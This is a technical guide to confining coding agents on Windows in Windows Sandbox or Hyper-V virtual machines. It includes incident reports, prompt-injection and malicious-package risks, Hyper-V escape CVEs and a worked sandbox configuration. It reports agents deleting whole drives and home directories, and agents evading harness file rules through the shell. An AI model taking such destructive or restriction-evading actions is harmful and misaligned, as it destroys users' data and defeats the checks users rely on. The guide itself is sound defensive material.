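# Windows Sandbox and Hyper-V isolation as disposable environments for coding agents

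## Why a coding agent on Windows might be given a disposable virtual machine

Windows Sandbox and Hyper-V isolation are Microsoft technologies for running software inside a temporary virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. Windows Sandbox opens a fresh Windows desktop in a window and erases it when the user closes it. Hyper-V isolation gives a container (a program packaged with the files it needs) its own small virtual machine. Both depend on Hyper-V, the virtualization technology in Windows, and both are older than coding agents, which have lately given people a new reason to want them. In a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, an AI model reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a programming task, often with little supervision.

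If a coding agent wrecks a disposable virtual machine, the user loses only that machine. How well this works depends on what the virtual machine shares with the real one. Using a disposable machine also involves extra setup, waiting and lost work.

### What a coding agent does on a computer

The model usually runs on a provider's servers. The developer installs a harness, a program that passes messages between the developer, the model and the computer. The developer starts the harness in a project folder and describes a task. The harness sends the description to the model with a list of available tools, the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run tests, and the harness carries out the call and returns the result. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of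 agents that damaged or leaked their users' files. Besides built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, a harness normally has a shell tool, which runs any command the model composes. Through the shell, the agent can use compilers, package managers, the version-control program Git and whatever else is on the machine.

Windows attaches the user's identity to each program the user starts, and any programs it starts normally inherit that identity. A command from the agent can therefore open, change or delete anything the user could, including documents and saved keys unrelated to the task. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default "can do everything the user can do". This access is convenient, but also partly necessary. Zhong and colleagues point out that programs read configuration files in the user's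 profile, package managers write to global directories, and developers work across several folders at once. An agent confined to one project folder would fail at much ordinary work.

The usual safeguard is to ask the user before a risky action. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or turn on Full Access mode and approve none. Neither option works well. Constant prompts wear people down, and Zhong and colleagues describe users who end up approving everything blindly or switching to a mode that never asks. OpenAI has since written its own sandbox for Windows, after considering and rejecting Windows Sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox runs Codex's commands on the user's real system but limits their access to files and the network (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

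### Mistakes, prompt injection and malicious packages

An agent can do harm by mistake. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and in 130 of them the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but left the tilde unescaped, so the shell read it as shorthand for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that directory instead.

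The best-documented case on Windows involves Antigravity, Google's development platform for agents. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knows a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript, wanted a program for rating photographs and sorting them into folders by rating. On 27 November 2025 the agent tried to clear the project's cache and ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). The `/s` option removes a folder and everything beneath it, `/q` skips the confirmation prompt, and `d:\` is the root of the D: drive. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover them, though he had most of them on another drive. He had switched on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. These details come from The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire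 drive out of existence* (2025), which is based on an interview with him, his Reddit post and a video of his Antigravity console. Google told The Register that it was investigating and did not dispute the account.

Newer models still delete files by mistake. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), traced most of them to sessions with full access and no sandbox. The model had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining `$HOME`, the variable that stores the path to the user's home directory, and had accidentally deleted the real home directory.

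Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that gets an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same context, and it does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 of their reports. In some of these, the agent leaked secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the machine.

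A malicious package can do harm even if the model makes no mistake. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent runs `cargo build`, the command that compiles a Rust program, on a project that depends on a compromised package. The package's build script runs during compilation. It reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give its holder access to remote servers, and changes the user's shell configuration. An approval prompt would have shown only a harmless-looking build command. A human developer who typed the same command would be attacked in the same way, but an unattended agent may install and build many packages before anyone looks.

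These counts are a poor guide to how common each danger is, because people report the failures they notice, and a wiped drive is much easier to notice than a copied key. The study is more useful for showing where the damage occurs. Among the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% concerned files outside the project, such as system files, personal files and secrets. A virtual machine that hides the rest of the disk could prevent much of that. It protects the project itself less, because the agent has to be able to change the project to be useful.

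### Kernels, virtual machines and containers

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory and devices. Ordinary programs run in a restricted processor mode, so they have to call the kernel to open a file or send data over the network. The kernel then checks whether the user running the program has permission. Every file permission in Windows therefore depends on the kernel working correctly.

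A container in its simplest form is a set of programs with a private view of files, processes and network, which the kernel maintains. In a process-isolated container on Windows, those programs use the same kernel as the host, the user's real Windows installation. This saves memory and time. But if a flaw in the shared kernel lets a program run its own code with kernel privileges, an attacker who exploits it controls the host's kernel too, and the private view no longer protects anything.

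The operating system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, has its own kernel. The hypervisor, a software layer beneath the operating systems, divides the physical computer into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Hostile code that takes over the guest's kernel therefore controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that provides the guest's disks, network and shared folders. Hyper-V has had such flaws, so this second barrier is not a guarantee.

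A virtual machine would have protected Tassos M.'s files because a guest has no access to the host's D: drive unless somebody shares it. The second kernel would have been irrelevant, since `rmdir` deletes what the user has permission to delete, without exploiting a fault. The overhead of a separate kernel is justified mainly as protection against hostile code, which may arrive in a package or through an injected instruction and may include an attack on the kernel.

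Microsoft has published criteria for deciding which of these separations it intends to maintain with security updates. It defines a security boundary as a logical separation between code and data that have different levels of trust. When somebody reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance where that is commercially reasonable. If either answer is no, Microsoft by default leaves the flaw to be considered for a later version of Windows.

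Microsoft's list of security boundaries includes the virtual machine boundary and explicitly covers Hyper-V-isolated containers. Microsoft's published commitment is to keep one guest out of another. It does not mention the host, though in practice Microsoft also patches escapes to the host. Windows Server containers that share the host's kernel are on a separate list of things people commonly mistake for boundaries. Microsoft advises against using these containers when the parties inside may be hostile to one another, and recommends Hyper-V isolation instead.

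Microsoft also does not count the line between an administrator and the Windows kernel as a security boundary, so it does not commit to defending the host's kernel from an agent with administrator rights. Installing developer tools often requires those rights. An agent that has them inside a virtual machine can take over the guest's kernel, but the virtual machine boundary still separates it from the host.

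Microsoft's security boundaries include virtual machines, the separation between user accounts, and AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications that declare in advance what they need. A lighter sandbox can therefore rely on boundaries for which Microsoft issues security updates, though it shares the host's kernel. By default, however, Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of Controlled Folder Access, which guards chosen folders against suspicious programs.

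### Inside the machine, or outside it sending commands in

One way to use a virtual machine is to install the whole agent in it. The harness, its file tools and every command then run in the guest and reach the host only through what the user has shared. The guest needs a login for the model provider, which hostile code in the guest might steal. Session history and settings are lost with the machine unless the user saves them elsewhere.

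The alternative is to leave the agent on the host and send only its commands into the guest. The login and the conversation stay on the host, so the user can erase the guest without losing either. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototype tools of this kind, for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. One of the three uses QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines.

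The weak point of this arrangement is whatever the harness does by itself. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the product's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools) and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) still run directly on the host. Zhong and colleagues documented the opposite gap in 77 reports, in which a harness applied rules to its own file tools but the agent bypassed them through the shell, for example by using `cat` to print a file it could not read with the built-in tool.

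Anthropic's guide compares six options, and they differ mostly in how much they enclose.

| Option for Claude Code | What it encloses | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Bash sandbox | Shell commands | Everything that file tools, MCP servers and hooks can reach on the host |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process, on the host's operating system | Paths and network domains the user allows; the shared kernel |
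| Development container | The whole process, in a Docker container that a code editor manages | The project folder, and any network the firewall permits |
| Custom container | The whole process, in a container the user configures | Whatever folders, credentials and network access the user grants |
| Virtual machine | The whole process, with a separate kernel | Whatever folders and network access the user grants |
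| Cloud session | The whole process, in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages | Repository access through limited credentials, and approved network hosts |

Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation and recommends it where a security policy requires a separate kernel. It says users should always use a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime when they start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. This option lets Claude Code act without asking first, so users can't catch mistakes at a prompt and only the isolation protects the system. The built-in Bash sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work, and it does not support native Windows. Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, or to a container or virtual machine.

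The guide also warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, even from inside a virtual machine, and that an agent with a writable project folder can damage the code in it. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, a claim relayed in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent had followed junctions (Windows pointers from one folder to another) as if they were ordinary folders. The post has since disappeared and the evidence is thin, but the mechanism is plausible. A virtual machine would not prevent such a deletion if the live files were in a folder that the guest could write to.

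Hostile code in a virtual machine can also use a writable shared folder to attack the host after the user has discarded the machine. Git, for example, keeps scripts in a project's `.git/hooks` folder and runs them automatically on events such as committing a change. If the code plants a script there and the project is shared with the host, the script can run on the host with all the developer's permissions the next time they work on the project. A plain shared folder doesn't block such writes. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks them in the `.git/hooks` folder at the top level of a project, and the company tells users to review their writable paths after an unattended run.

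### Five questions for each case

Disposable machines for agents differ a great deal in how their makers have settled these matters, and five questions make them comparable:

1. What is isolated? The machine may hold the whole agent or only its commands, and it may or may not have its own kernel.
2. What is shared? Folders, network access and credentials are the usual routes by which harm gets out.
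3. What survives when the machine closes? The user wants to keep the finished code and perhaps the installed tools, and to lose everything else.
4. How long does it take to be ready? A desktop that opens in seconds may still need many minutes of installation before an agent can compile anything.
5. Who can use it? The answer can turn on the edition of Windows, the hardware, administrator rights or a licence.

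## Windows Sandbox: how it is built, started and erased

Windows Sandbox comes with the professional editions of Windows, so for many developers it is the most readily available disposable machine. Microsoft designed it for people who have downloaded a program and are afraid to run it, rather than for coding agents. *Windows Sandbox* (2018), the Microsoft blog post that introduced the feature, describes how such a person opens the sandbox, pastes the program onto its desktop, tries it out and closes the window, after which Windows deletes everything in the sandbox. A coding agent also needs compilers, package managers, perhaps hours of running time, and some way to keep the finished code.

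The team wanted the sandbox to behave like an app while offering "the security guarantees of a Virtual Machine". These aims conflict. To make a second copy of Windows open quickly on a laptop, Microsoft let the guest share much more with the host than an ordinary virtual machine does, and the separation could fail at each shared part.

### Requirements and installation

Windows Sandbox requires Windows 11 Pro or Enterprise, a 64-bit processor with at least two cores, 4 GB of memory and 1 GB of free disk space, according to Windows OS Hub's *Windows Sandbox on Windows 11* (2026), a guide for system administrators. The guide recommends 8 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. Processor virtualization must also be turned on in the computer's firmware settings. These requirements have barely changed since 2018. A blogger's notes titled *Windows Sandbox* also list the Education edition as supported.

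Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox. This probably excludes many of the hobbyists and beginners who now use coding agents, since consumer laptops usually come with Home. Unofficial scripts can install the missing packages, and Windows OS Hub publishes one with a warning that the sandbox may not work afterwards. Microsoft does not support such installations, so they are a poor basis for a security measure.

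To enable Windows Sandbox on a supported edition, an administrator ticks it in the "Turn Windows features on or off" dialog or runs one PowerShell command, then restarts the computer. The full set of Hyper-V management tools is not needed. A developer whose Windows already runs inside a virtual machine must also turn on nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine host another. The first release worked only on Intel-type processors, but the feature now runs on Arm computers too. According to Arm's installation guide, these must be physical devices, not cloud virtual machines.

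Starting with Windows 11 24H2, Microsoft delivers a newer sandbox app through the Microsoft Store. The older app tries to upgrade itself when the user first opens it, which Microsoft says typically takes 30 seconds to 2 minutes. If the upgrade fails, the user can keep using the old version while Windows retries in the background. The newer app can share a folder or change the clipboard settings while a session is running, and it includes an early version of `wsb`, a command-line tool for controlling the sandbox.

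### Assembling the guest's Windows from the host's files

Windows Sandbox reuses the copy of Windows already on the host. An ordinary virtual machine has its own complete copy in a large disk file, which the user must download or install and then keep up to date.

Windows Sandbox can reuse the host's operating system files because most of them never change in normal use. According to Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox architecture*, the guest can safely share these unchanging files with the host, so its disk image holds only links to them. A small number of files change as Windows runs, and the host's versions contain traces of the user's settings and activity, so Windows keeps clean copies of these for the guest. The links and the clean copies together make up a full Windows installation, which Microsoft calls the dynamic base image.

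As a result, the image is small. Microsoft lists it as a 30 MB compressed package that takes up about 500 MB once installed. The team's 2018 figures were 25 MB and about 100 MB, so the installed image has grown about fivefold. These sizes exclude anything the user installs during a session, which goes onto a separate virtual disk that can grow to 80 GB in current versions.

In *Playing in the (Windows) Sandbox*, Alex Ilgayev (2021) of the security company Check Point reverse-engineers this mechanism on Windows 10 and describes a stack of virtual disk files. Windows creates the top disk anew for each session, under a random name. Below it are a disk created once per installation, a disk belonging to a saved snapshot, and a base template. A further disk, the base layer, has the folder structure of a complete Windows installation, but most of its system files are placeholders that point to the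 real files on the host.

He traced what happens when a program in the guest reads `kernel32.dll`, a library that almost every Windows program uses:

1. The guest looks for the file on its virtual disk and finds a placeholder.
2. A filter driver, which intercepts file requests inside the guest, redirects the request to a shared folder on the host. The request travels over VMBus, the channel that Hyper-V provides between guest and host.
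3. A server process on the host receives the request and looks for the file in the base layer, where it finds a second placeholder.
4. The same filter driver, running on the host, redirects the request to the real file in `C:\Windows\System32`.
5. The host sends the contents back to the guest.

The host provides this system share as read-only, so a program that tampers with Windows inside the guest does not alter the host's copy. Mapped folders, which are host folders the user chooses to share with the guest, are shared in nearly the same way. However, the user can make them writable, and the host process then applies the guest's changes to the real files.

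The guest therefore always runs the same build of Windows as the host. Updates to the host's system files also reach the guest, so the user never has to update the sandbox separately. But an agent on a Windows 11 computer needs an ordinary virtual machine, not the sandbox, to reproduce a bug that appears only on Windows 10 or an earlier release of Windows 11.

### Memory, processors and graphics

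Windows Sandbox also shares memory with the host. When two programs on one computer load the same library, Windows normally keeps a single copy in physical memory for both. Microsoft extended this to the sandbox with a technique it calls direct map. If the host has already loaded `ntdll.dll`, a library that nearly every program needs, the guest uses the same physical memory pages instead of loading a second copy. The sharing covers operating system program files, which are identical in the host and guest, and the development team says it exposes none of the host's secrets.

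An ordinary virtual machine usually reserves a fixed amount of memory while it runs. The sandbox's memory use grows and shrinks with demand, and if the host runs short, it can reclaim memory from the sandbox much as it would from any other program. The guest has 4 GB by default, which is enough for a small project but may not be enough for a large build or a browser test running alongside the compiler. The user can raise the amount in a configuration file.

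The sandbox has as many processor cores as the host. In most virtual machines, the hypervisor decides when each virtual processor runs, without information about which of the host's programs are urgent. In Windows Sandbox, the host's Windows kernel makes that decision, scheduling the sandbox's processors alongside the threads of ordinary programs. A high-priority task on the host can therefore interrupt less important work in the sandbox. The computer should stay responsive for someone who keeps working while an agent compiles a project in the background, though the build will slow down when the host is busy.

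Programs in the guest can also use the host's graphics processor if its driver supports version 2.5 or later of the Windows display driver model. Without such a driver, the main processor draws everything, which slows down games and other graphics-heavy programs an agent might test but doesn't affect compilers or command-line tests.

### Starting from a saved snapshot

The guest is still a second instance of Windows, and booting it takes time. Microsoft avoids most of the wait by booting the sandbox once and saving the contents of its memory and the state of its processors and devices to disk. Later sessions load that saved state instead of booting, so each one starts from the same point, with Windows already running but not yet used. The machine configuration that Ilgayev extracted from a running sandbox includes a reference to such a saved-state template.

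Launch times are poorly documented. The development team wrote in 2018 that the snapshot "significantly improves the start time" but gave no number. In March 2021, Ilgayev reported 10 seconds for a sandbox to which he had added FLARE VM, a collection of malware analysis tools, but he did not specify his computer's processor, memory or disk. A recent guide from TweakTown, a hardware news site, gives a launch time of "a few seconds", also without specifying a machine. The first launch after installation can take much longer, and Arm tells users to expect a few minutes.

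A later launch on an ordinary computer should take about ten seconds, but that estimate rests on one measurement from five years ago and covers only the time until an empty desktop appears. The agent, its language tools and the project's dependencies must then be set up in the guest, which usually takes longer than the launch.

In his experiment, Ilgayev avoided that wait by stopping the Windows service that manages the base layer, copying his tools into the layer's disk file and restarting the service. Every new sandbox then opened with the tools in place. A developer could in principle add a compiler the same way, but Microsoft offers no such option, and because the method edits undocumented system files, it may fail after any Windows update. A mistake in the base layer would also return in every later session, so even a "clean" sandbox would contain it.

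### Limits during a session

Only one sandbox can run at a time, even though the `wsb` tool gives each session an identifier. Microsoft's *Common questions about Windows Sandbox*, which also covers the newer Store version, states this limit, and Windows OS Hub repeated it in June 2026. Microsoft suggests using the sandbox to maintain several development environments, which in practice means keeping several configuration files and opening them one at a time.

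The limit matters because developers often run several agents at once, each on a different task. With Windows Sandbox, those agents would have to share a single guest, where one agent could delete another's files and hostile code in one project could read the other projects. Giving each agent a separate machine requires a different product.

The guest also lacks the Store, other built-in apps such as Notepad, and WinGet, Microsoft's command-line package manager. A user can still install a Store app from its package file, but an agent that relies on WinGet will fail until somebody installs it.

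The guest does not support the optional features in the "Turn Windows features on or off" dialog, which is a more serious gap for developers. These features include Hyper-V and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many Windows developers rely on for Linux tools. An agent in the sandbox is therefore limited to tools that run directly on Windows and cannot count on, for example, starting a Linux container to test a web service.

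Programs in the sandbox also cannot use most hardware. In replies to readers in 2018, the development team explained that a user can install a driver in the guest, but a driver for a physical device will not work properly because the sandbox does not expose the device. An agent could write firmware for a circuit board inside the sandbox, but someone would have to load it onto the board from the host.

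By default, the guest also has internet access through the host's network adapter and shares the clipboard with the host, so the user can copy files and text in both directions. These defaults are convenient for trying out an installer, but when an agent runs unattended, hostile code in the guest can send out whatever it finds there, and it may be able to read a password that the user copies on the host for some other purpose. The user can turn off both networking and clipboard sharing before starting the session.

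### Restarting the guest and closing the window

In early versions, a restart inside the guest ended the session. The development team wrote in 2018 that the sandbox did not support drivers that needed a reboot, and Ilgayev complained in 2021 that he could not install any program that required one. Since Windows 11 version 22H2, files and installed programs survive a restart that begins inside the guest, so an agent can install a tool that needs a restart and continue.

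When the user closes the window, however, Windows warns that it will permanently discard the contents, and if the user confirms, it deletes all software, files and state. For a coding agent, this includes the tools it installed, any saved login, the conversation history if the agent itself ran in the guest, any code that nobody copied out, and anything a malicious package left behind. A user who closes the window by mistake and clicks through the warning can lose a day's work.

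This deletion does not affect anything that left the guest earlier. Files in a writable mapped folder stay on the host, as does anything the user pasted there. If hostile code stole a key and sent it over the network, the user has to revoke it.

Some traces can also stay on the host's disk. Windows OS Hub warns that the sandbox's layer files can build up and take a lot of space, and that the most effective remedy is to remove the feature, empty its folders and reinstall it. The guide does not describe what those files contain. The configuration that Ilgayev published also specifies a host folder for a full memory dump of up to about 4 GB if the guest crashes, and that dump could contain a login or source code from the session. Both risks are minor for most developers, but someone with strict rules about handling client data should check these folders.

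An ordinary Hyper-V virtual machine keeps its changes until the user reverts them, so it suits an agent that needs the same large set of tools every day. The user can return the machine to a saved state after an accident, but has to install and update a separate copy of Windows and set aside memory and disk space for it.

### The record of the Hyper-V boundary

While the sandbox runs, the host opens files for it, shares memory with it and forwards its network traffic. A bug in the host code that does this work could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

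Security bulletins use the name Hyper-V for flaws with very different effects. A guest-to-host escape lets code inside a virtual machine take control of the host, which defeats the sandbox. A local privilege escalation gives more rights on the host to someone who can already run programs there. It does not defeat the sandbox, because the attacker starts outside the sandbox.

The flaws closest to Windows Sandbox are CVE-2025-21333, CVE-2025-21334 and CVE-2025-21335, which Microsoft fixed on 14 January 2025. They were in the Hyper-V NT Kernel Integration VSP, a driver through which the host communicates with lightweight virtual machines such as Windows Sandbox. Attackers were already using all three, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday January 2025* (2025), which cites Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A successful attack gave them the rights of SYSTEM, the account Windows uses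 to run its most trusted services.

Microsoft describes this flaw as a local elevation of privilege, "not any type of guest to host escape", in the advisory copied in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-21333* (2025). It could easily be mistaken for a sandbox escape because the driver serves the sandbox and attackers were already exploiting it. Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) noted that Microsoft did not at first specify where an attack began. Microsoft added answers to common questions to its advisory the next day.

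Hostile code in the sandbox therefore had no known way to escape through these flaws. They were more dangerous to a developer who ran an agent directly on Windows, where a malicious package could have used one to gain full control of the computer from the developer's ordinary account. Still, the driver exists to serve sandbox-type machines, so some of the code the sandbox relies on has been a weakness in the host.

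Microsoft also writes that traditional Hyper-V machines have "a strong boundary between the host and the guest", whereas container-type machines simulate that they are running on the host. Microsoft does not say that the sandbox's boundary is weaker, though some readers will infer it. The company still counts Hyper-V-isolated containers, which use closely related technology, among its security boundaries. The comparison confirms that the sandbox depends on a host driver that ordinary virtual machines don't need, which adds another place for bugs.

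Other Hyper-V fixes from this period also addressed attacks by people who already had access to the computer. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025090960* (2025) lists five flaws fixed in September 2025, including an access-control error and a timing error that let a local user gain higher privileges. Its February 2026 bulletin, *SB2026021079* (2026), lists four more flaws that require local access.

Real escapes appeared in the summer of 2026. Bulletins rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which also records whether an attack changes "scope", meaning that the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. A change of scope is a useful clue to an escape. Two critical Hyper-V flaws from June differ in this respect. CVE-2026-45607, covered in STAR Labs' *Windows Hyper-V* (2026), leaves the scope unchanged. CVE-2026-47652, covered in a second STAR Labs entry also titled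 *Windows Hyper-V* (2026), changes it, and Action1's *CVE-2026-47652* describes that flaw as a break in the isolation between guest and host.

An attacker needs high privileges to exploit CVE-2026-47652. That requirement is a real obstacle on a well-run server, but it offers little protection in Windows Sandbox because Windows signs in to the guest with a guest administrator account.

A worse flaw followed in July. CVE-2026-57092, which scored 9.9 for severity, affected the Hyper-V virtual switch, the software that connects virtual machines to a network. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. According to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) and Action1's *CVE-2026-57092*, an attacker with few privileges could use it to take over the host from inside a virtual machine. Windows Sandbox reaches the internet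 through a Hyper-V virtual switch, so an unpatched host was probably exposed whenever a sandbox had network access. Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered them less likely, according to the ratings in STAR Labs' *Windows VMSwitch* (2026).

In September Microsoft fixed at least two more escapes. CrowdStrike's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes CVE-2026-69603 as a memory overflow in the handling of requests to the hypervisor, and CVE-2026-80083 as a pointer error that an application in the guest could trigger. A third critical Hyper-V flaw that month, CVE-2026-72961, let an attacker who was already an administrator on the host break into an area that Windows shields even from its own kernel. Absolute Security's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) warns that an attacker might combine flaws like these to go from a guest to the host and then into the shielded area, but adds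 that nobody had confirmed such an attack.

| Fixed | Flaw | Where the attacker starts, and what they gain | Known attacks when fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2025-21333, 21334 and 21335 | Ordinary user on the host; SYSTEM rights on the host | Yes, on all three | Rapid7; GCVE |
| June 2026 | CVE-2026-47652 | Privileged user in a guest; control beyond the guest | None | STAR Labs; Action1 |
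| July 2026 | CVE-2026-57092 | Ordinary user in a guest; control of the host | None | Zero Day Initiative; STAR Labs |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-69603 and 80083 | Code in a guest; control of the host | None confirmed | CrowdStrike; Absolute Security |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-72961 | Administrator on the host; a protected area of Windows | None confirmed | CrowdStrike |

Four escapes in four months is a poor record for a boundary that people trust with hostile code. These bulletins concern Hyper-V in general, and Windows Sandbox uses only part of it, so they don't show that the flaws work against the sandbox. The lack of known attacks is encouraging, but escapes are hard to detect. CrowdStrike points out that an attacker who controls the hypervisor can stay below the level that most security software monitors.

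The alternatives have fared worse in at least one case. In the same September release, Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-85880, a flaw in the system that Windows programs use to exchange messages. Attackers were already using it to escape from AppContainer, the lighter Windows sandbox that shares the host's kernel, and gain SYSTEM rights. Inside a virtual machine, the same attack would have reached only the guest.

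These flaws also came amid an unusually large number of others. Microsoft fixed 972 flaws across its products in September 2026, by CrowdStrike's count. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted about 1,400 in October and about 1,090 in November. Attackers were exploiting only one of the November flaws when Microsoft released the fixes, and it was in Outlook. Childs attributes the low number to AI being better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, a virtual machine is most exposed in the days after a fix comes out, when the computer running it has not yet installed the fix. A developer who postpones Windows updates for a month to avoid interrupting a long agent run gives up much of the protection the sandbox was meant to provide.

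Security software on the host can generally monitor little of what happens inside the guest, so it may miss a malicious package that runs there. Such a package seldom needs to escape Hyper-V. To steal a key or plant code in a project, it can much more easily use the guest's network connection and a writable mapped folder, and the user decides whether to allow either.

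## A Windows Sandbox configuration file for a coding agent

The user makes both of these choices in a configuration file, a short XML file with the extension `.wsb`. Double-clicking the file opens Windows Sandbox with the folders, network access, memory and startup command it specifies. Without a configuration file, the sandbox opens with Microsoft's defaults, several of which are poorly suited to an agent.

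The example file configures a sandbox for Claude Code to work on a small JavaScript repository. The whole agent runs in the guest, along with Git and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

### The settings and their defaults

Microsoft's *Use and configure Windows Sandbox* lists ten settings.

| Setting | Default | Worked file |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped folders | None, but any folder the user adds is writable unless marked read-only | Two read-only, one writable |
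| Networking | On | On, because the model is in the cloud |
| Logon command | None | Runs a setup script |
| Memory | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Clipboard sharing | On, in both directions | Off |
| Graphics processor sharing | On, except on Arm computers | Off |
| Audio input (the host's microphone) | On | Off |
| Video input (the host's webcam) | Off | Off |
| Printer sharing | Off | Off |
| Protected client | Off | On |

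Most settings accept `Enable`, `Disable` or `Default`. Writing `Enable` or `Disable` explicitly is safer because Microsoft can change what `Default` means. An older version of Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox configuration* page listed graphics as disabled by default, while the current version lists it as enabled.

An agent doesn't need a microphone, and with the default setting hostile code in the guest could record the room. With a shared clipboard, hostile code could also replace a command the user had copied, and the user might then paste the altered version into a terminal on the host. Turning off the clipboard prevents this but is more of a nuisance, since the user can no longer paste a prompt or an error message into the guest. The user can instead write the task in a text file on the host, put it in a read-only mapped folder and tell the agent to read it.

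Microsoft warns that sharing the graphics processor may increase the attack surface, the host code that hostile software can try to exploit. A command-line agent loses nothing when sharing is off, and the guest may work better. *Windows sandbox edge and UI not fucntioning, just a plain white square* (Harold, 2025), a Microsoft forum thread, describes a sandbox that showed only blank windows, and the recommended answer was to disable graphics sharing.

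Protected client is the least well explained of the ten settings. The user sees the guest's desktop through the Remote Desktop Protocol, Microsoft's system for viewing another computer's screen. Protected client mode adds AppContainer isolation to that connection, presumably to limit how much of the host an attack on the program displaying the desktop could reach. Microsoft says the mode may restrict copying files in and out, which doesn't matter here because the clipboard is already off. The guest evidently keeps its internet access, since 26zl's *windows-sandbox-dev*, a GitHub project that sets up a sandbox for testing software, turns the mode on and still downloads all its tools.

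The 8 GB memory setting is meant for a host with 16 GB. If the user sets a value too low for the guest to start, Windows raises it to 2,048 MB.

### The worked file

The user first creates three folders on the host. `C:\AgentBox\kit` holds the tools and the setup script, `C:\AgentBox\source` holds a copy of the code, and `C:\AgentBox\out` is empty. This is the complete configuration file, `agent.wsb`:

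```xml
<Configuration>
  <vGPU>Disable</vGPU>
  <Networking>Enable</Networking>
  <AudioInput>Disable</AudioInput>
  <VideoInput>Disable</VideoInput>
  <ProtectedClient>Enable</ProtectedClient>
  <PrinterRedirection>Disable</PrinterRedirection>
  <ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>
  <MemoryInMB>8192</MemoryInMB>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\AgentBox\kit</HostFolder>
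      <SandboxFolder>C:\kit</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\AgentBox\source</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\source</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\AgentBox\out</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\out</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
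    </MappedFolder>
  </MappedFolders>
  <LogonCommand>
    <Command>cmd.exe /c start powershell.exe -NoExit -ExecutionPolicy Bypass -File C:\kit\setup.ps1</Command>
  </LogonCommand>
</Configuration>
```

All three host folders must exist before launch, or the sandbox fails to start. Their paths must be absolute. `SandboxFolder` sets where each folder appears in the guest. Without it, the folder appears on the guest's desktop. One reader of Microsoft's 2019 announcement of configuration files reported an error after mapping two folders with the same name this way.

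Windows maps the folders before it runs the logon command, so the command can call a script in one of them. The setting takes only one command, and Microsoft advises using a script for anything with several steps. Another reader of the announcement found that the script ran in the background and could not tell when it had finished, so they used `start` to open a visible window. The `-NoExit` option keeps that window open after the script finishes.

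The setup script, `setup.ps1`, copies the tools to the guest's own disk, makes a working copy of the code and starts the agent:

```powershell
robocopy C:\kit C:\tools /E
$env:Path = "C:\tools\git\cmd;C:\tools\node;C:\tools\agent\node_modules\.bin;$env:Path"
git clone -b main C:\source\app.bundle C:\work\app
Set-Location C:\work\app
$env:ANTHROPIC_API_KEY = (Get-Content C:\kit\key.txt -Raw).Trim()
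claude
```

Many tools try to write to their own folder, which fails if that folder is read-only, so the script copies them first.

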